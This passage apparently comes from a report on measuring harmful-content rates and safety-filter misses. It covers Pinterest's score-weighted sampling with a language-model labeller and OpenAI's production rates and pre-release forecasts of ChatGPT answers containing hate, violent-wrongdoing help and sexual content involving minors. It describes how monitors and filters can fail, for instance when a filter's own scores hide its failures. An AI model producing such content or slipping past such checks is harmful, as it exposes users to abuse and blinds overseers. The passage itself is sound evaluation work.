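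If both exponents are 1 and ε is negligible, the views cancel in the estimate, and each sampled post counts in inverse proportion to its score:

estimated share = Σ (Y/s) / Σ (1/s)

where Y is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. Suppose a sample has 50 posts with a score of 0.5, of which 20 are violations, and 50 posts with a score of 0.01, of which none are. A fifth of the sample breaks the rule, but the estimate is 40/5,100, or 0.8% of views.

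Dobi and colleagues calculate a 95% interval from how far each weighted post moves the estimate, which in this example gives 0.4% to 1.2%. They also report an effective sample size to show how much uneven weights reduce precision. Here the 100 posts give about as much precision as 52 equally weighted ones. But a single violation among the low-scoring posts would raise the estimate to 2.7%, well above the interval, so the interval is only as reliable as the risk scores.

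A language model labels the sampled posts using a policy description that specialists have reviewed. Before launch, its labels must meet a minimum standard on posts that specialists labelled. After launch, people check a random part of each day's sample. In internal tests, the model's F1 score was within about 0.5% of that of human reviewers. The study describes an optional correction for labelling errors, the Rogan-Gladen correction, but Pinterest doesn't apply it to its main figures and monitors the error rates instead. The published intervals therefore cover only sampling error. They are adequate for detecting week-to-week changes if the labelling errors stay constant, but less adequate for establishing the rate itself.

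Pinterest has run the system daily for over a year. The table shows typical settings for three kinds of violation, which aren't named in the study.

| Policy area | Labels per day | Violations in the sample, relative to sampling by views alone | Smallest detectable change between weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50,000 | 6.0 times | 6.0% |
| B | 100,000 | 11.4 times | 6.5% |
| C | 10,000 | 10.8 times | 5.0% |

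Finding more violations doesn't guarantee a more precise estimate, as the 80/20 split between type A and type B showed. Dobi and colleagues show narrower intervals only in a simulation with 300,000 artificial posts, 0.5% of which were violations. They also observe that day-to-day changes often come less from sampling error than from labelling decisions and shifts in topic, which a larger sample would not fix.

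Pinterest keeps the rates confidential, but the table allows a rough lower limit. If its last column follows the study's formula for weekly comparisons, a day's estimate for area B has a standard error of about 4% of the rate, which requires at least 500 violations among the 100,000 labels. Dividing the violation rate in that sample by its 11.4-fold enrichment gives a rate of at least 0.05% of views, which is at least 15 times the hypothetical filter's failure rate. With the same enrichment, measuring that filter to within a standard error of 10% would take nearly 300,000 labels, compared with 3.3 million for naive sampling. It would also require a judge with hardly any false alarms.

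A chatbot developer copying this design would do better to take the risk score from a separate model, whose errors differ from the filter's, than from the filter itself. When the filter fails, it has often scored the exchange as harmless, so a program using that score would rarely sample the failure and would give it a very large weight when it did.

### Production figures from developers

Anthropic's production figures for its classifiers, given earlier, concern wrongful blocks, not misses. OpenAI has published figures that come closer to measuring misses. Williams and colleagues had a model grade samples of real ChatGPT answers for 11 kinds of disallowed or harmful content, such as hate and help with violent crime. Any such answer is a failure of the whole system, because it got past the model's training and any other safeguards. The figures don't show which safeguard should have stopped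 it, how much harmful content the safeguards did stop, or what share of harmful requests got through.

In OpenAI's tests, difficult prompts predicted failure rates in deployment poorly. These prompts are real requests that made earlier models misbehave. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the share of them that drew help with violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while the rate in production fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 answers. Across three releases, production rates changed by at least half in 13 cases. The difficult prompts predicted the direction of change in seven of those cases, while replayed ordinary conversations predicted it in 12.

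### A forecast checked after release

Williams and colleagues also compared their forecasts for GPT-5.4 with the rates they later measured in production. The table gives both per 100,000 answers, along with the rate for the previous model, GPT-5.2.

| Category | Previous model | Forecast | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
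| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Violence | 11.4 | 11.5 | 13.7 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 7.2 | 7.9 | 12.3 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 13.3 | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| Mental health | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

Nine of the 11 forecasts were within a factor of two of the observed rate, which is impressive for rates this small. The worst, for extremism, was 3.5 times too low. But eight of the 11 were too low, and the observed rates add up to 41% more than the forecasts, so a developer using the forecasts to decide on a release would have been somewhat too optimistic.

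On average, the forecast was no better than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. It did better than that assumption on 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the study. It was more useful where rates changed by at least half, doing better in 8 of 11 such cases.

The team registered its first forecasts before the release, but improved the simulation afterwards and registered new ones in April 2026, a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. The forecasts in the table were therefore made without knowledge of the results, but not entirely in advance.

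The study also separated errors caused by a changed mix of conversations from errors caused by an unrealistic simulation. With a perfect simulation, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. This suggests a developer's recent traffic predicts its traffic after the next release well, at least when the product changes little. But the team applied the same exclusions before and after the release, so the comparison can't be used to tell whether the excluded users behave differently.

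The same model judged both the simulated and the real answers. Its false alarms would raise both the forecast and the observed failure rate, so the two could match even if both were too high.

According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the method can measure failure rates as low as about 1 in 200,000 messages. The hypothetical filter's rate is six times that, so the method could measure it. A filter against the most dangerous requests may need to fail far less often, and OpenAI still considers adversarial testing necessary for such rare failures.

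No one appears to have published this kind of comparison for a safety filter on its own. A developer could make one by registering an estimate of how often the filter will let harmful content through, then having people review a weighted sample of the exchanges it allowed after release.
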